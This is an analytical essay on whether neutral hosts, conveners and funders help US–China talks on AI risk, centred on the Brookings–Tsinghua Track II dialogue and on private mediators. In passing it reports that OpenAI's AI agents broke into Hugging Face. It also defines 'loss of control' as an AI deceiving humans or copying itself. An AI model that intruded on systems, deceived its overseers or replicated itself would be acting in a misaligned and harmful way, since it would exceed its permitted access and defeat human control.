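# Neutral Hosts and Conveners for US–China Talks on AI Risk

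## Neutral hosts, conveners and Chinese suspicion of containment

Companies in the United States and China make the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. For several years, officials, scientists and former diplomats from the two countries have met to discuss the dangers of these models, including attacks on power grids, help with biological weapons, military accidents and the loss of human control. Many of these meetings have taken place in third countries, including Switzerland and Singapore. United Nations bodies and private nonprofits also offer to convene talks. Part of the case for these hosts and conveners is that many people in China suspect that Western talk of AI risk serves to hold China back, so an invitation from someone other than the Americans might be easier to accept.

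The results so far do not obviously support that case. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A planned second round did not go ahead after Donald Trump returned to the White House, according to *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), a paper from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. The two governments reached their 2026 agreements in China or the United States. In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (Associated Press, via ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*,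 2026). After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

One earlier agreement was made in a third country. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi, both in Lima for a regional summit, affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Still, the talks that stalled were held in a neutral city, and the two governments reached most of their agreements on AI in each other's cities. Either a neutral host matters less than hosts believe, or something else changed between 2024 and 2026.

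### What "neutral" can describe

People who call a meeting neutral may mean its venue, its convener or its funder. The convener is the person or body that invites the participants and shapes the agenda. The funder pays for the flights, the hotel and the staff, and often for the research that the participants read beforehand.

Suppose a dozen Chinese and a dozen American experts meet for two days in Vienna, which neither side regards as the other's territory. A Washington think tank chose the guests and wrote the agenda, and a California foundation paid for the meeting. The agenda opens with the dangers of freely downloadable models, a field in which Chinese companies are strong. A Chinese guest who arrived suspecting an American scheme would have no reason to drop that suspicion. If the same people met in Beijing and a Chinese university wrote half the agenda, control over the discussion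 would be fairer, even though the venue would no longer be neutral.

A neutral host is a country or body that provides the place or the organisation and that neither side regards as belonging to the other. The two sides can disagree about whether a host is neutral. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats China's promotion of UN-led frameworks for AI as a threat to the American position. Readers who share that view may not consider a UN agency a neutral convener, even if Beijing finds it acceptable. Some organisers therefore rely on co-convening instead of a third party, with Chinese and Western figures or institutions running a meeting jointly and sharing control of the invitations and the agenda.

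### Three tracks

Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments, the only kind in which participants can commit their states to anything. In Track 1.5, serving officials, usually acting in a private capacity, join outside experts. Track II brings together experts and former officials, and governments can disown whatever they say.

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks for about two years after Geneva. Xiao (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, however, that Track II dialogues "continued quietly" during that period. Xiao Qian has watched these exchanges first-hand as deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. She lists their subjects as loss of control, AI-enabled cyber and biological threats, the meaning of terms, and confidence-building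 measures.

The value of these unofficial dialogues is open to dispute. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* sensibly separates joint research and a shared vocabulary, which survived the political freeze, from coordination of regulation, standards and enforcement, which did not. The first cannot substitute for the second. Chinese participants have doubts too. In Tsinghua CISS's podcast episode *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), Xiao and her guests, including the head of AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, discussed whether Track II is "merely talking". So an unofficial dialogue's survival for years in a third country is evidence that people will attend it, but weak evidence about what governments will agree to.

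### The suspicion and its grounds

In Chinese usage, containment means an American effort to stop China's rise, including its progress in AI. The charge that AI safety serves this end was loudest in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking the leading companies to slow down. An editorial in the state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as reported in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, put the charge more plainly in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), saying that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running."

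Li Yuhua's commentary in Huxiu, *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), accuses the Americans of laying a "Hongmen banquet" for China, a reference to a feast in 206 BC at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. In Li's account, if China declined an invitation to join a common slowdown, Americans would accuse it of shirking its responsibility for global safety. If it accepted, it would face model tests, monitoring of its computing power and outside verification, and existing American industry standards might well become the template for these.

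These are polemics, and newspapers like the *Global Times* choose experts who suit them. The academic version of the argument is calmer and more useful to a negotiator. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies, set it out in *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026) on the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing. She wrote that China will not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks for risk assessment, technology review or compliance "defined unilaterally by the US", and she rejects any process in which "one side writes the standards and the other submit to inspection." In her account, China can support compatible formats for evaluating models, common terms for risks and exchanges on testing methods. But it cannot treat one country's test results as international compliance standards, and a safety evaluation must not become a pretext for auditing a model's weights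 (the numbers that make up the trained system), its training data or its core engineering.

The suspicion rests primarily on chip export controls. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), a Guancha.cn interview from August 2026, Cai traced these controls through three administrations. Trump's first administration restricted particular firms, notably Huawei. Joe Biden's targeted the whole process of building frontier models in China. It restricted advanced computing chips and the machines for making them from 2022, and added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, in 2024. Officials called the policy a "small yard, high fence", but Cai observed that its scope kept growing. Trump's second administration has added a drive to spread American chips, models and standards around the world. Because the policy has outlasted two changes of president, Chinese officials have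 little reason to attribute it to the attitude of one administration.

Explicit American statements about keeping the lead in AI are another ground for Chinese suspicion. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that during the Beijing summit Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead, and that its lead was why the Chinese government was willing to discuss guardrails. Amodei's essay acknowledged that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also proposed measures, including tighter chip controls, that Amodei believed would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". Global Times quoted that passage in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Amodei does not speak for the US government, and *Beijing calls Amodei's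 AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) complained with some justice that the Chinese response treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. But some former officials hold much the same view. The Fudan paper cites Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the US National Security Council and thinks the government should keep tightening export controls while it talks to China about AI safety.

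Dong Ting, also at Tsinghua, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that defining the risk has become a contest in its own right. She reasons that nobody can measure the danger of AI as physicists measure the yield of a bomb, so each party names the risk it is best placed to manage as the greatest. On her account, when Americans stress existential risk from frontier models, they cast Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable to controlling it. She applies the same reasoning to Europe's talk of ethics and China's talk of AI safety as a global public good, which makes her argument harder to dismiss as propaganda.

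### Chinese voices who take the risks seriously

None of these scholars concludes that the dangers are invented. Dong insists that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential however one defines the risk. Cai wants the two governments to discuss loss of control in autonomous systems, AI-enabled cyberattacks and red lines in nuclear command. Xiao writes that many experts on both sides have similar fears, and that some risks are too large for any one country to handle.

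Others have gone further in public. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, and Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in Davos a month earlier for the official dialogue to resume. The same survey describes an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, which warns that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which the American nonprofit MIRI compiled to find such statements, includes a warning from the Beijing researcher Zeng Yi that AI could cause human extinction in the long term. In a speech in Shanghai in July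 2026, Xi called on countries to always keep AI under human control.

Some evidence also comes from outside the elite. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) analyzes 61 mainland Chinese media sources on four Western essays about advanced AI, including an earlier one by Amodei. About 85% of the sources took no position for or against the essay they covered, and the overall tone was serious and sympathetic. These findings are a counterweight to the *Global Times*, but only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although all four essays discuss it, and several editors cut or softened passages that named China as an adversary. Many readers therefore read the argument about risk without the parts that feed the suspicion.

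Many of the Chinese who would attend already accept that the risks exist. The obstacle for a host is their suspicion of how Americans will use an agreement about those risks.

### How a neutral host could help, and why it might not

A neutral host may give both sides equal standing. When talks are held in Washington, the American side controls the building, the security and the press room, and the Chinese delegation comes as a guest. In a third city, neither side is the other's guest, which should matter somewhat to a government that objects to joining other people's frameworks. But the two countries can get much the same benefit by taking turns as host, as their presidents did in 2026.

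A neutral place may also make talks less politically risky at home. American critics already dismiss technology talks with China as having too much process and too little substance, and a trip to Beijing is easier for them to attack than a trip to Geneva. This probably matters more for mid-level officials than for a president, who can choose to ignore the criticism.

A Chinese author argues for neutral venues most directly on grounds of secrecy. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, which first appeared in English in *Foreign Policy*, Xiao (2026) calls safe venues, whether online or in third countries, "essential for frank dialogue and technical exchanges". She argues that researchers need to be able to disagree openly without political or regulatory trouble for themselves or their employers, and without finding later that travel has become harder. Her request is for scientists and technical experts, for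 whom crossing a border can itself be a risk. She does not ask for the government talks to be held in a third country, or suggest that doing so would make anybody less suspicious of American motives.

Shared control of the agenda is the benefit that would answer Cai's complaint most directly. A third party can collect proposals from both capitals, drop the items that either finds intolerable and invite experts whom neither would have chosen alone. This takes a convener whom both sides trust, or two who share the job, rather than just a venue. No host, however, can make up for the lack of a clear Chinese agenda. Xiao notes that the Chinese government had not published one for the renewed dialogue, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed items.

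The main reason to doubt that a neutral venue would ease Chinese suspicion is that the suspicion concerns American policy and who writes the standards, and the location of talks changes neither. American chip rules apply to Chinese buyers wherever diplomats meet. Li objects to American tests becoming the world's tests, and meeting in Switzerland would not change who wrote them. Cai asks for reciprocity, limits on what counts as a security matter, and openness to other countries. Talks could meet or fail all three conditions in either Washington or Geneva. If Dong is right, a host who announces a conference on "frontier AI risk" has already adopted one side's description of the problem.

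Governments may also be able to agree without suspicion falling first. Analysts disagreed about this in September 2026, after American and Chinese negotiators in New York discussed an alert system for AI incidents. George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, said that substance would come only once the two sides had built mutual trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua said that such a system requires no strategic trust beforehand, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Events in November support Sun's view. Xiao had advised against new technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing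 power. Bessent still came home with an agreement on military AI, though so far he has described a principle and not a means of checking it.

### Testing whether a venue mattered

Assessing a venue's effect on a meeting first requires knowing who chose the place, who set the agenda, who paid, who came and what followed. The meeting can then be compared with what would probably have happened elsewhere, to see whether the venue changed who came, what they discussed or what they agreed. If the outcome was unusual, timing, the participants' rank or the state of US–China relations may explain it better.

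The contrast between Geneva and the summits of 2026 shows why the second half of the test is needed. Teams of officials met in Geneva, while the presidents made the later agreements, and the government in Washington changed between the two. According to the Fudan paper, both countries' trade negotiators were coordinating the AI agenda by May 2026, and they already had a channel in regular use. The technology had also advanced. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and talk of incident channels no longer seemed hypothetical. Any of these factors could explain the difference even if the location had no effect.

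Another difficulty is that venues are not chosen at random. Governments may turn to neutral ground when relations are too bad for a visit, in which case neutral hosts will get the hardest talks and a worse record than they deserve. Unofficial dialogues partly avoid this problem, because some have repeatedly brought together much the same people in more than one kind of place.

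## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in third countries

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has held a Track II dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) since October 2019. CISS counted fourteen rounds by June 2026. No other Track II dialogue on the subject seems to have run longer, although the website China-US Focus calls it only "one of the earlier initiatives". The same two institutions have convened every round, but the teams have met in Beijing, in several third countries and, during the pandemic, online. The dialogue therefore gives some idea of how location affects the talks when the conveners stay the same.

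### From Beijing to Munich, Venice and Dubai

The project began in Beijing in July 2019, when Tsinghua hosted the World Peace Forum, an annual security conference, with a special session on AI. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a webinar about the dialogue, Xiao Qian said that Brookings then asked Fu Ying, who chaired CISS at the time, whether the two countries' experts could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) credits Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, with creating the dialogue.

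Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said in the webinar that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race while the two governments barely communicated about it. He worried that each side would misread what the other was building. He also thought that norms on nuclear weapons had formed between two powers before spreading to others, and that norms on AI might do the same.

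Fu and Allen (2020) write in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* that the teams met for a day in Beijing in October 2019, for another in Munich in February 2020, and online in October 2020 because of the pandemic. The organisers have published little about the next five rounds. Xiao and Zhu write that the teams kept up two dialogues a year even when relations were at their worst, and chose third countries whenever they met in person. The ninth round took place in Munich in February 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, so the teams held six rounds in the forty months after October 2020, just under the two a year that Xiao and Zhu describe.

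Details of the later rounds come mainly from the Chinese side. CISS (2024) reported that more than 30 people met in Venice in October 2024. The teams returned to Munich in February 2025 to exchange definitions, which appeared in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). More than 30 people met in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS's report on the thirteenth round (2025), and more than 40 met in Munich in February 2026 (CISS, 2026). Dashes in the table mark details that the organisers do not appear to have published.

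| Round | Date | Place | Participants | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2019 | Beijing | — | Rounds 1–3 together: off-limits targets, human oversight, off-limits data, international norms |
| 2 | February 2020 | Munich | — | As above |
| 3 | October 2020 | Online | — | As above |
| 4–8 | Between October 2020 and February 2024 | — | — | — |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | — | First six glossary terms |
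| 10 | Between February and October 2024 | — | — | — |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | Over 30 | Catastrophic risks of advanced AI, disinformation, future plans |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | — | Twenty risk-related terms, nine of them with definitions |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | Over 30 | Risk tiers, "loss of control", non-state actors, AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | Over 40 | "Loss of control", risk tiers, non-state actors, nuclear and biological security, alignment |

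Xiao and Zhu say that the teams met in "third countries", which is more accurate than Brookings's term, "neutral countries". Germany and Italy are NATO allies of the United States, and American forces use bases in the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese team accepted these places despite those ties.

Convenience probably explains some of the choices too. All four known Munich rounds fell in February, the month of the Munich Security Conference, which many participants might attend anyway. Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense who now leads the American team, said in advance that the 2025 round would be held on the sidelines of that conference. In 2026 CISS also held a dialogue with European experts in Munich on 10 February, the day before the American round began (CISS, 2026).

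### How the two teams work

Xiao and Zhu write that the two institutions jointly decide on the venue, topics, format and participants. In Venice, two Brookings fellows and Xiao each moderated a session, and Kahl and Xiao closed the meeting. The organisers do not mention any role for the German, Italian or Emirati governments. The third countries provided a place to meet, but nobody from them convened the talks.

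The money came from the Minderoo Foundation, founded by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, and the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank. Fu and Allen listed both as organisers of the first three rounds, alongside Brookings and CISS. This is a weak point if neutrality requires a neutral funder, since neither funder is Chinese and one is American. Forrest also promotes his own cause, under the slogan "no harm to citizens", and limits on targets were among the first topics. But civilian casualties are an obvious subject for any talks about AI weapons, and CISS had an equal say over the agenda.

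The organisers call the dialogue Track II rather than Track 1.5, but Xiao and Zhu write that the two institutions invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. CISS also does research for China's foreign, science and finance ministries, according to a June 2026 collection of essays by Xiao and other members of its AI project.

Meserole told the webinar that the teams kept their early meetings confidential, which took some pressure off the participants. He remembered the silence as lasting a few years, but Fu and Allen's essays appeared fourteen months after the first round. He also said that dinners and side conversations let people get to know one another, and he thought the relationships formed in the first meetings helped the dialogue survive the move to video.

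Meserole gave most weight to a set of memos that each side wrote before the early rounds, explaining its understanding of how AI systems fail. He reasoned that if American planners believe the Chinese do not understand these failures, they will expect China to field unsafe weapons quickly and will be tempted to cut corners to keep up. Chinese planners face the same temptation. After each team had read the other's memo, it was harder for anyone to argue that the other side was ignorant of the dangers.

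The scenario exercises had a similar purpose. Real cases of military AI were scarce, so the two sides invented some, involving autonomous weapons, systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle. Jacquelyn Schneider, a specialist in war games at the Hoover Institution, designed many of the American scenarios. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found the differences informative because they showed what each side feared most. Later, when the two sides met in person, they played full games in which mixed teams of Americans and Chinese tried to stop an AI error from escalating.

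The Chinese side has also contributed ideas, proposing in the first rounds that weapons be graded on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that rules about human control could vary with the level. Xiao told the webinar that CISS had built a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, who meet among themselves between rounds even when they cannot all attend the dialogue. The field hardly existed in China in 2019, so this pool may be one of the dialogue's more lasting effects.

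### The glossary, "loss of control" and risk tiers

The dialogue's best-known product is a glossary of AI terms published in August 2024. Early on, the participants found that they were using the same words for different things and set up a working group on terminology. Xiao said they took encouragement from the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

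The American and Chinese experts wrote separate definitions for the AI glossary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains only the American experts' definitions, and the Chinese experts' appear in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), China Daily's report on the webinar, describes a "shared glossary" with a common framework, and Xiao and Zhu wrote in April 2024 of consensus on 25 terms. That consensus was presumably about which terms mattered and what each side meant by them.

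The entries on autonomous weapons show why the teams kept two versions. The American experts used the Pentagon's definition of a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Chinese experts quoted a paper their government submitted to UN talks in 2022, which proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. In the CISS text, a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern, because its autonomy plays no part in killing. If both governments promised to restrict autonomous weapons, they might be promising quite different things. Dong Ting, who joined the working group in 2023, told the webinar that the aim was to understand why the two sides define things differently.

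In 2025 the teams moved on to the risks of advanced AI. The American experts call a risk catastrophic if it would do lasting harm to a fifth or more of a country's people, or leave half or more of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. They define existential risk by the same thresholds applied to the whole world, which is well short of the human extinction the term usually suggests. They define loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. Brookings added one new term in January 2026, probably "loss of control", since the Dubai round had discussed it two months earlier. The teams were still clarifying the concept in Munich that February.

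They have also worked on sorting AI risks into tiers. They discussed safeguards for specific scenarios in Dubai and returned to the subject in Munich, but CISS's accounts mention no agreed scale. A shared scale would help governments decide which incidents are serious enough to report through a channel like the one that the two presidents agreed to set up in September 2026.

Members of both teams have also written about terrorists and criminals misusing AI. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed that the two countries agree on common safety guidelines for models, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up emergency hotlines. Without common guidelines, he argued, malicious users would pick whichever country's models had the weakest safeguards. Two Chinese scholars and one American responded. Qi Haotian of Peking University broadly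 agreed, but wanted cooperation to start with small, specific steps. The order of the essays gave the American side the lead, since Chan set out the problem and the Chinese scholars commented on his answer.

### Did the dialogue prepare the Lima statement?

The organisers' largest claim is that the dialogue contributed to the statement by Biden and Xi in Lima in November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had not said this before. Kahl told the webinar that the dialogue had identified this as an area of agreement, and that he was proud the presidents had then "endorsed this principle". Forrest went further and said the progress on human control "came from the publication of a common glossary".

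Forrest's version is hard to believe. The American glossary has entries on command and control and on meaningful human control, but none on the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

Some evidence supports Kahl's more careful version. In April 2024, seven months before Lima, Brookings published the two teams' common understanding that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Fu and Allen had listed no such agreement in 2020, when the teams agreed only on human oversight of AI weapons in general, so the experts apparently agreed on the nuclear point between 2020 and 2024. Schneider recalled that even the first scenarios she brought to the dialogue dealt with AI and nuclear use, and that the participants were more willing to discuss it than she had expected. Both governments could learn of the result through the observers and summary reports.

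But American officials did not need a Track II dialogue to introduce them to the idea of human control over nuclear weapons, because the United States, Britain and France had committed themselves to it in a paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls more than a year of negotiation with China over the Lima statement. Officials must therefore have started by the autumn of 2023, before the experts' understanding was published. Sullivan says the obstacles were Chinese scepticism about American proposals to reduce risk and Russia's opposition to similar language in multilateral bodies. He calls Track II talks valuable, but does not credit them with any part in the statement. Other unofficial channels also existed, including a separate AI dialogue that the Chinese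 People's Institute of Foreign Affairs runs with American experts. It held its third meeting in February 2025, according to Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025).

It is also unclear which way the influence ran. Chinese experts who do research for the foreign ministry would have a fair idea of what their government could accept. When they agreed to the nuclear principle, they may have been giving the Americans an early sign of Beijing's position rather than changing it. That could still have helped by showing American officials that the idea was worth pursuing. But none of the participants who make the claim names an official who used their work. In the CISS collection of June 2026, Qi Haotian writes that Track II dialogues on military AI have had a real influence on policy, but he gives no example. He adds that the next goal should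 be to get their results into military decision-making. The evidence shows at most that the dialogue tried out the idea in advance.

It is easier to show that the presidents' statement influenced the dialogue. When the teams met in Dubai a year after Lima, they used the statement as the starting point for their own discussion of AI and nuclear weapons.

An outside article, Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, similarly credits the dialogue with helping to lay the groundwork for the official talks of May 2024. If it did, the groundwork was not enough, since Ryan Hass of Brookings, one of the dialogue's leaders, later called those talks "diplomatically unprepared".

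### Why it lasted, and what the venue added

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded beside a UN conference, R. David Edelman, a former official and an American member of the dialogue, told Hass that the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He meant that both governments fear an unintended conflict and the misuse of AI by terrorists. He also valued its deniability, and said that officials rarely have time to explore ideas at such length.

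Xiao told the webinar that the experts had built some trust among themselves, which is compatible with Edelman's view, since he was talking about governments. She said that political tension had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited", and that new American sanctions made it harder to hold the dialogue at all. She attributed its survival to the importance of the subject, the belief that experts should prepare the ground when governments were not ready to talk, and the example of the nuclear glossary. Neither she nor Edelman mentioned the venue, and Meserole did not include it in his list of lessons.

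The dialogue's history also gives little reason to think that a third country was essential. It began when an American delegation went to Beijing, and it later continued by video, with participants in their home countries. CISS's experts do travel to the United States for unofficial talks. According to a notice on the CISS website, the centre's director, Da Wei, attended another senior Track II dialogue there shortly before or after the Munich round of February 2026. Meeting in Europe also did not protect the dialogue when sanctions strained it.

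Meeting in third countries probably made the dialogue easier to hold, since neither team had to be the other's guest when relations were bad. A meeting alongside the Munich Security Conference also needs less justification than a special trip. But bringing thirty or forty people to Venice or Dubai is expensive, so the third-country rule depended on funders willing to keep paying for it.

Joint ownership seems a better explanation for why the dialogue lasted. Each institution had a say over the topics and the guest list, so neither could turn the meetings into a forum for its own standards, which is what Cai Cuihong and other Chinese critics fear from American invitations. The Chinese team could propose scenarios and write its own definitions. Continuity also mattered, because people who had met many times could resume a difficult subject where they had left it. Hass said that some meetings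 seemed to achieve nothing and others made sudden progress. A project with only one year's funding would not have survived that pattern. These causes can't be properly separated, because the dialogue has had joint conveners from the start. Only the venue has varied, and the dialogue continued through each change.

The memos and scenarios dealt with the fear that the other side was too ignorant or reckless to handle AI safely, rather than with the suspicion of containment. The Chinese participants still raise containment in their own writing. Qi warned in his reply to Chan that rules focused on "restriction or containment" could hold back legitimate innovation and widen the technological gap between countries. Zheng Lefeng, the other Chinese respondent, wanted to avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes". Xiao, who has taken part since the first round, wrote in June 2026 that Americans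 should stop treating every question of AI governance as a matter of technological containment. All three support more cooperation on the risks.

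## Private mediators and Western-funded nonprofits

Brookings and Tsinghua could hold a joint dialogue because each already had standing in its own capital, which a private mediator or small nonprofit lacks at first. Both sides may accept such a convener more easily because it represents neither government, but they also have more reason to ask who funds it and why.

### The Shaikh Group's meetings in Geneva

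The Shaikh Group, a private mediation firm known for its work on the Middle East and North Africa, arranged two confidential meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023 between Chinese experts and AI companies from the United States and Canada. The *Financial Times* first reported the meetings in January 2024. Other outlets mostly retold its report, so their coverage doesn't independently confirm it.

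Scientists and policy experts from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and Canada's Cohere met people from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024). Google DeepMind received a briefing on the talks but did not take part. The Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were also absent, which left the two sides unevenly matched. OpenAI can change how it trains and releases its models, while a Tsinghua professor can at most advise the Chinese companies and ministries that make such decisions.

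The accounts differ on what governments did. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* says that the organisers briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand, while Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* says only that the three governments knew about the meetings. Firstpost writes that they gave "support", which is probably too strong. The Chinese embassy in London told the *Financial Times* that China backed efforts to discuss AI governance and develop rules by broad consensus. That statement describes general policy and doesn't endorse these meetings.

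Participants said the talks had let them discuss the risks and encourage investment in safety research. *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (Cohen, 2024) quotes one attendee who saw "no way for us to set international standards around AI safety and alignment" unless this group agreed. That was a large claim, since the group did not include Google DeepMind or China's biggest technology companies. The talks also reportedly contributed to discussions around the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July 2023 and Britain's AI summit that November. None of the accounts identifies a proposal that passed from the talks into those discussions, and the Security Council met in the same month as the first Geneva session, which left little time for the talks to influence it.

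The firm probably contributed most by inviting the participants. The two governments held no official talks on AI in 2023, and a mediator with no AI products could approach both competing companies and Chinese institutions. But the Chinese companies did not attend, even with a private mediator and a Swiss venue, and the accounts don't explain their absence or name a funder.

### The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and Tsinghua

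The Geneva-based Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) is a much larger mediator, with more than 300 staff. It has worked in China since 2008. In 2024 and 2025, HD and Tsinghua's CISS co-hosted four meetings between Chinese and European experts on AI and international security. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes the discussions.

The experts sorted the risks and then worked through scenarios. In one, a military decision-support system misidentifies a civilian ship. They traced the danger to poor training data and automated decisions, and also to the lack of any standard way for agencies and countries to contact each other after such an incident. In another scenario, involving AI-enabled weapons in a land conflict, they tried to separate the responsibility of the system's designers from that of its operators and of the people overseeing their decisions.

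They moved from the scenarios to confidence-building measures, steps rivals take to make accidents and misreadings less likely. They wanted to start with technical faults such as bias and unreliability, and to exchange information about incidents and vulnerabilities. Their most specific suggestion was to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so people have time to judge.

According to the summary, participants consistently agreed only that the risks are urgent and that dialogue should continue. This is a modest result for four meetings, even for experts who cannot make military commitments. They also recommended inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers, as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue already does.

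No American team took part, so the series cannot show whether a mediator eases Chinese suspicion of the United States. HD was also closer to a European counterpart than to a third party. But CISS was willing to work with a Western mediator as an equal. The published text has some Chinese diplomatic phrasing, such as its description of China and Europe as "two major forces for global peace and stability", so CISS evidently helped shape the wording as well as the meetings.

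### Advice for organisers

In October 2023, the month of the second Shaikh Group meeting, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) published *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide to running unofficial meetings on AI risk with American and Chinese participants. They drew on handbooks by Track II practitioners and on the history of the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both Cold War blocs discussed nuclear weapons. They acknowledged that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues, and the handbooks deal mainly with violent conflicts, so the guide's advice is informed but untested.

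They recommend neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, because they think people may be more willing to attend and more comfortable speaking freely there. Neutrality is only one of four qualities they look for in a location, along with comfort, opportunities to socialise, and easy access, including visas. They took this list from Peter Jones, an experienced organiser of Track II meetings. They give no example of a neutral location changing what a meeting achieved.

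Most of the advice on conveners concerns their conduct. Facilitators should be open about why they took the job, because participants who later discover an unexpected motive will trust them less. Jones, whom the guide cites, thinks facilitators should be impartial but need not be neutral, meaning they can state a view while treating everyone fairly. This standard suits AI safety nonprofits, which exist because their founders hold strong views about the risks.

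Guest and colleagues recommend funding from "non-partisan" foundations, by which they mainly mean funders without strong ties to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish line on the participating countries. As a caution, they cite Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whose heavy funding of Pugwash damaged the conferences' credibility in the United States because Americans considered him biased towards communism. Their standard does not cover a funder's nationality, so an American foundation could easily meet it.

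The guide considers Chinese perceptions more carefully when it discusses whom to invite. Including people from other countries might make a meeting feel less like a contest between two powers. But the guide notes that of the ten countries producing the most AI research, only India was neither the United States, China nor a clear American ally. Extra guests could therefore make the meeting seem tilted against China. Inviting experts from neutral or China-allied countries would correct this, but they might have less relevant expertise.

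Some of the suggested subjects would be contentious today. The guide suggests that participants consider licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release, and tracking of large computing clusters. In a 2026 Huxiu commentary, Li Yuhua treated tests and monitoring of computing power as parts of an American trap. The guide tells organisers not to assume that its proposals are desirable and to let participants shape the results, but a Chinese guest would be right to ask whether an organiser had followed that advice.

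### Who pays

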